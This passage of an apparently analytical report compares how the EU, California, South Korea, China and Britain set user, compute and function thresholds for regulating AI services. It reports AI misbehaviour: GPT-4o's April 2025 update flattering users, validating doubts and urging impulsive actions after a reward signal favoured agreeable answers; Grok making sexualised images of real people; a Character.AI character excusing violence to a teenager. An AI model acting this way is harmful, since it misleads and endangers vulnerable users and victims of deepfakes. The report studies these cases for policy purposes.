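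A Commission spokesperson confirmed within a week that regulators were assessing ChatGPT (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*). The Commission hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, but it was still assessing the service on 27 April, when OpenAI published its next user figure, about 159 million (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). It designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act four months later and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*).

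| Date | Step | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes a figure of 120.4 million | 0 |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes a figure of 159.1 million | 187 |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT | 313 |
| About 1 January 2027 | The duties begin | 436 |

ChatGPT's duties will begin more than fourteen months after the disclosure. *DSA* (Lacourt, 2023) records that the first group of services had to publish their figures by 17 February 2023, and that the Commission designated 17 platforms and two search engines on 25 April, only 67 days later. At that speed, the Commission would have designated ChatGPT at the end of December 2025, and its duties would have begun at the end of April 2026, eight months earlier than they will.

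The true lag is longer, because the published number is an average over the preceding half-year. Given how fast the feature was growing, it had probably passed 45 million users in a single month by spring 2025. That would leave well over a year and a half between crossing the threshold and any extra duties. Use kept rising in the meantime, and *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI's help page, lists an average of 185.6 million monthly users for the six months to 30 September 2026, roughly two in five people in the EU.

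Most of this delay came from deciding how to classify ChatGPT, which will take less time for the next chatbot with a web search. Counting users makes only two waits unavoidable, one for a published figure and the other for the four months a company has to prepare. Politics may also have contributed. *Searching for Answers* warns that the Commission is a political body as well as the enforcer, which exposes its decisions to pressure from the United States, whose government has called the EU's digital rules discriminatory. There is no direct evidence that such pressure slowed this decision.

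OpenAI could have challenged its designation in court, as Amazon did. The usual time limit of two months and ten days from notification would have run out around 10 November 2026, and no challenge from OpenAI seems to have made the news. Its first risk assessment isn't due yet, because the Act sets the deadline at the day the company's duties begin (legalblog.ie, *Large Platforms & Engines*). OpenAI has to publish the assessment only after its first audit, so outsiders may not be able to read it until 2028.

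### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results "in any format". The last phrase helps the Commission because it covers written summaries as well as lists of links. The harder parts of the definition are "intermediary service" and "all websites".

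Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT with web search clearly qualifies as an online search engine. Some publishers block it from their sites, but the words "in principle" in the definition allow for that, and even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. They also rely on Recital 119 of the AI Act, under which an online search engine may use a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into one answer. To show that searching is a large part of what ChatGPT does, they cite a press figure that it uses the web for 46% of queries.

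An intermediary, though, normally passes on or stores what other people have written. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the Tilburg University law scholar Marco Bassini points out that the category is based on the assumption that a company stays essentially neutral towards the content, while a chatbot mostly produces its own. He sees the problem in determining where compiling other people's material ends and editorial work begins. Tobias Mast, quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers the classification reasonable but similarly notes that even ordinary search engines are a special case under the DSA, and chatbots are more so.

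Lorente and Gardhouse base their answer on what users put into ChatGPT. ChatGPT stores prompts so that users can return to a conversation, and the DSA classes a service that stores information at a user's request as a hosting service, a type of intermediary. Paying users can also build custom versions of ChatGPT, with their own instructions and files, and publish them for others to use. Lorente and Gardhouse think these custom GPTs meet the definition of an online platform because they make user-made content available to the public. They therefore call ChatGPT a hybrid of search engine and platform, and want OpenAI to assess the risks of both functions.

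The Commission also calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but it means a combination of conversation and search, since its announcement describes an AI system that responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The announcement does not mention custom GPTs, and the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine.

Labelling ChatGPT a platform might have helped OpenAI avoid liability for its answers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, explains that the law on platforms rests on safe harbour, the principle that a company isn't liable for material its users upload. Applied to a chatbot, the label could suggest that the model's answers are someone else's content. This danger looks smaller in Lorente and Gardhouse's version of the argument, because they accept that the answers do not count as hosted information. Safe harbour would then cover a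 user's custom GPT but not what ChatGPT writes. Still, a company sued over a harmful answer would have had good reason to claim safe harbour, and the Commission avoided inviting that claim by calling ChatGPT a search engine.

When *Searching for Answers* appeared in February 2026, no court had ruled on how the definition applies to generative AI. If OpenAI doesn't bring a challenge, the question may not reach a court until the Commission fines a provider.

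### Chat without a web search

Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no search, such as when someone asks for help with a difficult letter or talks through a bad week. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission early in 2026 whether search and chat were one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps. The announcement did not settle this. Stan relays an example from Politico in which the DSA should now cover a request to list the candidates in a local election, but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

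The answer matters because the second conversation could influence a voter more than the first. It also determines whether the Commission can act on ChatGPT's effects on users in mental distress, which tend to arise in long personal conversations.

Lorente and Gardhouse would count a chatbot's answers as search even when it doesn't search the web. A model learns from a large part of the web during training and keeps what it learned in its parameters, which they compare to a search engine's index. They cite research in which models recalled many facts through simple, regular operations on their internal representations, somewhat like looking up an entry. A user with a question gets the same result either way, so they think excluding these answers would put form above substance.

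Lorente and Gardhouse's case is weakest for models without a web connection. The Act's definition of a search engine refers to searching websites, which these models don't do. They can't find pages published after their training, and they usually can't identify the source of a fact. As Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge, the Act also defines a search engine's users as people who submit a query and see information that is "indexed and presented" in reply. If learned parameters count as an index, every language model that answers questions is a search engine, including one running offline on a laptop. Legislators would probably have worded the definition differently if they had wanted that result.

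Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, reach a similar conclusion by a narrower argument. They describe the 159.1 million search users as only a portion of ChatGPT's user base in the EU, and say the decision does not appear to separate its functions. But the risk assessment must cover the service's "related systems", and they see a case that the chat function is one. Even if it isn't, they argue, OpenAI has to examine how the underlying model selects, ranks and cites sources, and therefore its training data and design. The Commission's announcement seems to allow this reading, since it mentions powers to examine the functions behind each service and "any related system".

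Earlier designations could support either side. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging, and PPC Land reports that WhatsApp was designated because Channels, its public broadcasting feature, had 51.7 million users. OpenAI could argue that chat, like private messaging, falls outside the designation. However, private messages on WhatsApp have little to do with Channels, whereas the same model writes ChatGPT's answers whether or not it searches. ChatGPT also starts searches automatically, often halfway through a conversation. It would be hard to assess search separately from chat, so the "related systems" argument seems more persuasive. The decision may contain more detail than the announcement, but Mast noted on 3 September that the Commission had not yet published it.

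The dispute could decide whether a smaller chatbot reaches the threshold. A chatbot might have 80 million monthly users in the EU, of whom 35 million use its web search at least once a month. OpenAI's method would count only those 35 million, and the chatbot would have no extra duties. Lorente and Gardhouse would count all 80 million, because users don't control when a chatbot searches. If only search users count, the company could stay under the threshold by making the model search less often, which might well make its answers worse. A companion chatbot with no web search could grow to any size without being classed as a search engine.

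The duties fit some risks whichever reading prevails. A chatbot that summarises the news may keep readers away from the sites that reported it, and the risk assessment must cover media pluralism. *Searching for Answers* cites an estimate that people click through to sources 95.7% less often from chatbots than from ordinary search. The figure comes through the News Media Alliance, a publishers' group with a stake in the issue. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its right to data to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers can now run the same kind of study on ChatGPT. This risk comes strictly from reach, because a newspaper loses almost nothing when one reader skips an article.

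### Grok's images on X

In the winter of 2025–26, people on X used Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children from ordinary photographs. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*, a user typed an instruction under a photo, and Grok produced a realistic altered version.

The most widely quoted count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog. On 22 January 2026 it estimated that Grok had generated three million sexualised images in a matter of days, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) gives the period as less than two weeks and adds that thousands of the images appeared to show minors. Three million images in under two weeks is more than 200,000 a day. This is a campaigning organisation's estimate, and not all the images were necessarily illegal, because "sexualised"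 covers more than the law forbids. Even if only one in a hundred was illegal, that would be 30,000 illegal images.

On 9 January, before any regulator had ruled, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. Creatives Unite's *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* notes that people could reportedly still get similar results elsewhere, including on Grok's own website. X later introduced safeguards meant to stop the tool from undressing real people.

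The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January, four days after the watchdog published its estimate. X had been a designated platform since April 2023, so it already had to assess and reduce the risks of its service, including those of new features. The Commission therefore did not have to decide whether Grok was a platform, a search engine or neither, and Grok's own number of users was irrelevant. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes the question as whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of deploying Grok's functions on the platform. According to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026), the case rests on Articles 34 and 35, which will also apply to ChatGPT.

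The Commission had already said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a designated service had integrated them, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. A company that adds a chatbot to a platform with 45 million users therefore takes on duties for the chatbot from its first day, while a company that launches the same chatbot separately takes on those duties only once the chatbot itself has enough users. The proceedings over Grok likewise concerned its use on X, not its standalone website.

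The Commission opened the Grok case quickly, but a decision may still take a long time. PPC Land's list of enforcement steps, which runs to 31 August 2026, shows no further steps in the case. The case against the shopping platform Temu gives an idea of the usual pace. The Commission opened it in October 2024, issued preliminary findings nine months later and imposed a €200 million fine in May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. If the Grok case took as long, a decision would come around August 2027.

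X had been under these duties for more than two years when the images appeared. The DSA let the Commission investigate at once, but it did not prevent the harm. If the investigation finds that X added Grok's image tool without first assessing it, the problem was that X did not comply. If X did assess the tool and judged the risk acceptable, the duty itself is weaker than it looks, because the company assesses its own risks first and an auditor reviews that assessment only later.

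### A ban at any size

The EU has since banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, regardless of how many users a system has. The ban is part of the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

For this harm, a rule without a threshold makes sense. The person in the picture is the victim and may never have used the tool, so the number of users is a poor measure of how many people it harms. An app with 5,000 users who each make ten pictures a month would produce 600,000 a year while staying far below the threshold of 45 million users. A capability threshold would work no better, because apps that undress people in photographs have existed since 2019, long before today's frontier models, and need only a fraction of the computing power those models use.

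A platform's reach still affects how far the pictures spread. On X, a picture made in seconds could appear directly below the original photograph, where the victim's friends and colleagues would see it. The DSA covers this spread by requiring X to consider how its own design spreads illegal content, while the ban covers making the image. A company that runs both the generator and the network can now breach both laws over the same picture.

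The Omnibus also changes who enforces the AI Act. Originally, national authorities supervised most AI systems, meaning finished products, while the AI Office supervised general-purpose models. The AI Office now has sole authority over AI systems inside designated platforms and search engines. The office is part of the Commission, which also enforces the heavier DSA duties, so one institution can examine Grok on X under both laws. Before the change, a national authority might have investigated Grok's image tool under the AI Act while the Commission investigated X under the DSA.

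Reach thus matters in the AI Act in a second way, beyond Annex XIII. A service's user count can determine who supervises the AI inside it, even where the same rule applies to everyone. An undressing app with a few thousand users breaks the same ban as a tool on X, but a national authority has to find it and shut it down.

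## Rules in California, South Korea, China and Britain

The EU put its compute threshold in one law and its main user threshold in another. California and South Korea have also used both kinds of threshold, each for different duties. China and Britain count users too, but they combine the count with a third kind of test, based on what a product does.

### California's law on frontier models

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines frontier models by training compute. *California SB 53* (2025), the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, sets the threshold for a general model at more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

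Every developer of such a model must publish a short report when it releases one, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, explain how they test for catastrophic risk and how they protect unreleased models from theft, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. These additional duties can apply to a model that nobody outside the company has used.

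The legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test also reduces the obligations of frontier companies with little revenue. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but had no customers, would have to report incidents. It wouldn't need a safety framework, and it wouldn't need a release report until it let someone else use the model.

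SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
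- a model escaping the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out harm spread over many users. If a chatbot seriously harms 30,000 people a year in 30,000 separate conversations, no single incident comes near the threshold of 50. Adding the cases together would not meet the definition either, because bad advice to a distressed person is not on the list. One death can be enough to trigger the duty to report incidents, but only if the cause was loss of control over the model or someone stealing, altering or gaining unauthorised access to its weights.

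The legislature recognized that the compute threshold might also miss catastrophic risks. It found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation may then be needed. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. A user count would make it hard for developers to tell, because they don't know before training how many people will use a model.

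New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act also uses a $500 million revenue figure but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

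### A user threshold that lasted two months

California used the number of users to address a different problem, telling AI-generated media from real recordings. Its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that had more than one million monthly visitors or users and was available in California. The definition in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) does not require the million users to be Californians.

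California's duties began on 2 August 2026. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, a company had to put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio its system made, identifying the company, the system and the time. It also had to offer a free tool for checking whether a file came from that system, and let users add a visible label. Each violation cost $5,000 a day. Text was exempt, although a system that produced only text still counted as a generative system.

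SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 and immediately removed the threshold, which had applied for 59 days. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), a news organisation that tracks California bills, the Act now covers any generative system that the public can use in the state. SB 1000 also dropped the optional visible label.

The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) records two reasons legislators gave for removing the threshold. They wanted the duties to cover people who download and modify open-source systems, even if they have very few users. The bill's author also argued that marking content is cheap compared with developing a model, which weakens the usual case for exempting small companies.

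The second reason is stronger. Someone who modifies an open model to make fake nude pictures is unlikely to add a marker because the law requires it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) acknowledges that common software can remove watermarks, one kind of marker. But many small companies are careless rather than malicious, and a cheap duty with no user threshold makes sense for them. The same analysis cites a finding that people visited "nudification" websites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024. Those visits were spread over many sites, so a threshold of one million users per system could have missed some of them.

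California's rules still depend on the number of users for platforms where people see the pictures. From January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must check for the hidden markers and show users what they find. A larger platform can spread a fake further, so the number of users is a better guide to harm for platforms than it was for companies that make image generators.

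### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) lists three areas that the act covers: high-impact uses, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency about generated content. Compute determines which models fall under the rules for high-performance AI, while the number of users helps determine whether a foreign company needs a representative in the country.

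South Korea's safety duties start at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. This figure comes from a September 2025 draft decree, which the government said it would finalise largely unchanged, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. A separate draft notice, described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, adds criteria based on risk. Developers of covered models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, prepare for incidents and report the results to the government.

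Asia Business Daily reported when the draft came out that no model met this standard, though the government expected some to do so soon. Epoch AI's estimates already put the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 above 10²⁶ operations. The government may have relied on official figures, or judged that Grok 4 didn't meet the extra criteria. South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's, and its safety duties applied to few models, if any, at first.

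A foreign AI company with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three conditions, which the law firm Shin & Kim traces to Article 36 of the Act and Article 29 of the decree:

- total revenue of at least one trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
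- an average of at least one million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

The user test is harder to meet than it looks because it counts daily users. An app with eight million monthly users in the country who each open it three days a month has about 800,000 users on an average day, which is under the threshold. A company that meets none of the conditions can still need a representative if the government has fined it for disobeying a corrective order.

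*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, complains that these thresholds exempt all but the largest technology companies. That seems right for the first and third conditions but not for the second, because many start-ups take in $6.6 million a year from AI services and the condition does not appear to be limited to sales in South Korea. IAPP's wider complaint about weak enforcement is more convincing. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative as 30 million won, about $21,000. For a company with one trillion won in revenue, that is 0.003% of a year's sales.

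User numbers are a good test for requiring a local representative. The representative answers the government's questions and submits safety reports, and the government has most reason to want a local contact when many of its citizens use the service. The requirement is also unrelated to how dangerous the model is. But this test ought to work together with the test for safety duties, and the two can give different results. A foreign laboratory with a very powerful model, no revenue and no Korean users might have safety duties but no representative in the country to answer for them.

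### China's rules for human-like companions

In late December 2025, China published draft rules for "anthropomorphic" AI services, meaning chatbots that behave like people. Singer and Sheehan (2026), who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, say the rules target addiction and other psychological harm from companions and chatbots. They see this as a large expansion from China's earlier focus on controlling online content. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, adopted the final measures with four other authorities on 10 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic Interactive Artificial Intelligence Services*). The measures took effect on 15 July (Chen 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*).

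These rules cover a service because of what it does, whatever its size. Its user count affects when it has to undergo a security assessment and send the result to the provincial branch of the regulator. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the draft required companies to assess a service when it went online, when new technology was likely to change it greatly, when it reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when it might affect national security or the public interest.

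The final measures kept both user thresholds. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*, the first assessment comes before launch and another comes when a service reaches either threshold. Most services will probably reach the active-user threshold first, but the registered-user threshold also covers an app that a million people have joined and most have left, which may still store many intimate conversations.

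China's thresholds are very low for a country of about 1.4 billion people. The threshold of 100,000 active users is roughly one person in 14,000, whereas the Digital Services Act's is one in ten. China's test therefore applies to a service soon after it becomes established.

A second assessment is useful because a company can't answer some of the questions before it has users. The draft required it to examine how long people use the service, how old they are, what they complain about and which uses are high-risk. With 100,000 active users, a company can check whether teenagers spend four hours a night talking to a character, which it could only guess before launch. User growth triggers only the second assessment, so a service that never grows has still had its first.

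### Britain's small but dangerous services

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search engines and to services where people can see what other users post. All of them must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must protect children from harmful material. The Act also sorts some services into categories with extra duties, and the most influential platforms, in Category 1, have the most. They must give adults tools to filter out material that encourages suicide or self-harm, offer users a way to verify their identity, let them avoid unverified users, and apply their own terms of service consistently.

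Under the original bill, a service could enter Category 1 only if it met conditions on both its number of users and its functions. Critics pointed to small forums where members encouraged each other to commit suicide or spread extreme hatred. In July 2023 the House of Lords backed an amendment from the Conservative peer Nicky Morgan that changed the "and" to an "or". The government accepted the change, which gave ministers the power to put a service in Category 1 because of its functions alone.

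They have not used it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, advised the government in March 2024 to set two ways to qualify for Category 1, and the government adopted both in regulations that took effect in February 2025. A service qualifies if it recommends content to users and has more than 34 million monthly users in the UK, about half the population. It also qualifies if it recommends content, lets users forward or share it, and has more than seven million monthly UK users. Search engines have their own category, which starts at seven million users. A third category covers services with direct messaging and more than three million users, so a forum with 20,000 members falls outside all three.

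Suicide-prevention charities, including Samaritans and the Molly Rose Foundation, objected that the government had ignored the purpose of the amendment. The Lords had changed which conditions could be enough, but the Act still gave ministers some support for their choice, because it required them to consider how easily, quickly and widely a service spreads content when they set those conditions. A small forum can seriously harm its visitors without spreading anything widely.

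The government replied that the duties on illegal content and children apply to every service, and that Ofcom had set up a team to supervise small but risky ones. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so those duties cover the worst material on suicide forums. In April 2025, Ofcom opened its first investigation of an individual service under the Act, into one such forum.

This reply is fairly convincing about the forums, more because the Category 1 duties would add little than because the basic duties are strong. A filter for suicide content does not help someone who has joined a forum to read it. Requiring a forum to apply its own terms consistently achieves nothing if the terms permit the harm. The critics were right that danger doesn't depend on size, but the extra duties had been written for large platforms. Protecting people from a small, dangerous service requires a regulator that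 can find and block it.

The user thresholds may also cover a large service that few people consider dangerous. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, went to court in 2025 because the seven-million route could put Wikipedia in Category 1. Many of Wikipedia's volunteer editors are anonymous, and the foundation feared that the rules on unverified users would expose them or let vandals block their corrections. It argued that it might have to cut Wikipedia's British audience by about three quarters or disable important features to stay out of the category.

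The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025. Mr Justice Johnson stressed that this did not give Ofcom or the government a "green light" for rules that would significantly impede Wikipedia's work. Ofcom had not yet decided whether Wikipedia belonged in Category 1, and the judge left open a further challenge if Ofcom put it there. Wikipedia's case is the reverse of the suicide forum's. Lowering the thresholds to cover the forum would also have covered more sites like Wikipedia.

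### Character.AI and rules based on function

Companion chatbots are an example of the small-service problem in AI. Character.AI lets people hold long conversations with invented characters, many of them made by other users. A bill analysis for the California Legislature cites a statistics website's figure of 20 million active Character.AI users in 2025. The source is weak, but if the figure is roughly right, Character.AI has less than 2% as many users as ChatGPT.

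In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. Two Texas families sued that December. One of them alleged that a character had told a 17-year-old it could understand why children kill parents who limit their screen time. A federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with several families, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the deaths. By then Character.AI had stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

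A user count works as a measure of total harm only if the risk to each user is similar across services. For example, a companion app with 500,000 users that seriously harmed one in 2,000 of them a year would harm 250 people, as would a general chatbot with 50 million users that harmed one in 200,000. A threshold of ten million users would catch only the chatbot, although the companion app's users would be a hundred times more likely to be harmed. Nobody has measured these rates for real products, but they plausibly differ a good deal, because companion apps attract lonely people and encourage long conversations.

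In October 2025, California passed SB 243, which defines the products it regulates by their function. The law covers any AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) sets no minimum number of users. Rowe (2025) notes in *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* that the law applies to OpenAI as well as smaller companies such as Character.AI and Replika.

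The duties fit the harm quite closely. To run a companion chatbot, a company must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users in crisis to a helpline. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that the chatbot is not human. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

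The laws in this section would treat the same small companion app very differently. Suppose an app has 400,000 monthly users in each of Britain, California, South Korea and China, and half of them open it on an average day. Its model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the company earns $30 million a year, all from the app.

| Rule | Test | Does the app meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
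| South Korea, safety duties | At least 10²⁶ FLOP | No |
| South Korea, local representative | One million daily users, or enough revenue | Yes, through AI revenue |
| Britain, Category 1 | More than seven million users, plus functions | No |
| China, further security assessment | 100,000 monthly active users | Yes |
| California, SB 243 | Works as a companion | Yes |

Only the Chinese and Californian companion rules deal with the app's main danger. The Korean rule gives the government someone to contact. In Britain, the basic duties might still apply to the app. Ofcom told companies in November 2024 that a chatbot counts as user-generated content if one user makes it and others can talk to it, as on Character.AI. An app whose company wrote all the characters would not be covered on that ground.

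A trigger based on function applies from a product's first day, without anyone having to count users, but its boundary is hard to draw. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, as well as video-game characters that can't discuss mental health or sex. A general assistant that remembers its users and chats warmly about their day is harder to classify. The word "only" suggests that the law covers it, since people use it for company as well as for work. That breadth is tolerable while the duties are a notice, a helpline referral and a published procedure, but it becomes burdensome when the duties grow.

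California's rules on companion chatbots grew in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 1119. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it. The law uses the same definition of a companion chatbot as the earlier rules. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child may use a chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Chatbots must not simulate romantic interest in a child or encourage the child to rely on them for emotional support.

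SB 1119 may leave a temporary gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminders, but most of the replacement duties begin only on 1 July 2027. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so for six months companies would still need the suicide-prevention procedure but apparently not the reminders.

Start-ups objected to the cost of these rules. The American Innovators Network argued that they burden small companies disproportionately, according to *AB 2023*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a companion bill. There may be many such companies, since a fiscal analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 1119* cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide.

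Legislators responded to this objection by exempting some companies from the most expensive duty. SB 1119 requires an independent child-safety audit by 2029 and every two years afterwards, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Press reports in 2025 put Character.AI's revenue in the tens of millions. If its revenue stays below $500 million and it lets children use its companions again, it will have to assess the risks itself but won't need an outside audit until 2032.

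## GPT-4o and users in mental distress

Unlike Character.AI, ChatGPT is a general assistant. From May 2024 to August 2025 its standard model was GPT-4o, which was a frontier model when OpenAI released it. By April 2025 o1 and other reasoning models had overtaken it at mathematics and coding, but according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

### The update of April 2025

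On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with people, praises them or confirms their beliefs more than the facts justify. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

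OpenAI says it trained the update with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

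Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 points on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings count for more than a third of the total, even if nobody intends that result.

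Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

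The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but a model that safely answers a direct question about suicide can still encourage a delusion during a long, friendly conversation. OpenAI has since said that it will treat personality problems and similar issues as possible reasons to block a launch.

### Removal, return and retirement

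OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some had become attached to it. OpenAI (2026) said that these users wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. If ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, that was at most about 800,000 people a day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that the model remained available through the API, so some people may still be talking to it in other companies' apps.

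Those last users were a tiny share of ChatGPT's total, but they may have been at unusually high risk because they had chosen the model partly for the way it talked. A count of users doesn't measure any difference in risk between them and people who ask for a recipe.

### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. With the 800 million weekly users OpenAI announced that month, the first group would be about 560,000 people and the second about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

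No newer estimates seem to have appeared. If the same rates held for the 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, the numbers would be 840,000 and 1.8 million.

These estimates count people in distress and don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Someone may come to ChatGPT in crisis and get good advice. The estimates also date from more than two months after GPT-5 became the standard model, so they describe ChatGPT as a whole and can't be attributed to GPT-4o.

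Some of the people counted may not be in distress. OpenAI accepts false alarms to find more of the real cases, and when a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose 0.04% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector flags all of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, about 240,000 of them wrongly.

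Distress on this scale would be unsurprising even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. That figure is yearly and OpenAI's is weekly, so comparing them requires an assumption about how long the signs last. If ChatGPT's users made plans at the American rate, and each person who did showed signs of it in their chats for five or six weeks of the year, about 0.15% of users would show signs in any given week, which matches OpenAI's figure. Nobody knows the real duration, and many people would never mention a plan to a chatbot. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia, only one of the conditions that cause psychosis, affects about one person in 300. OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania together is one user in 1,400 in a week.

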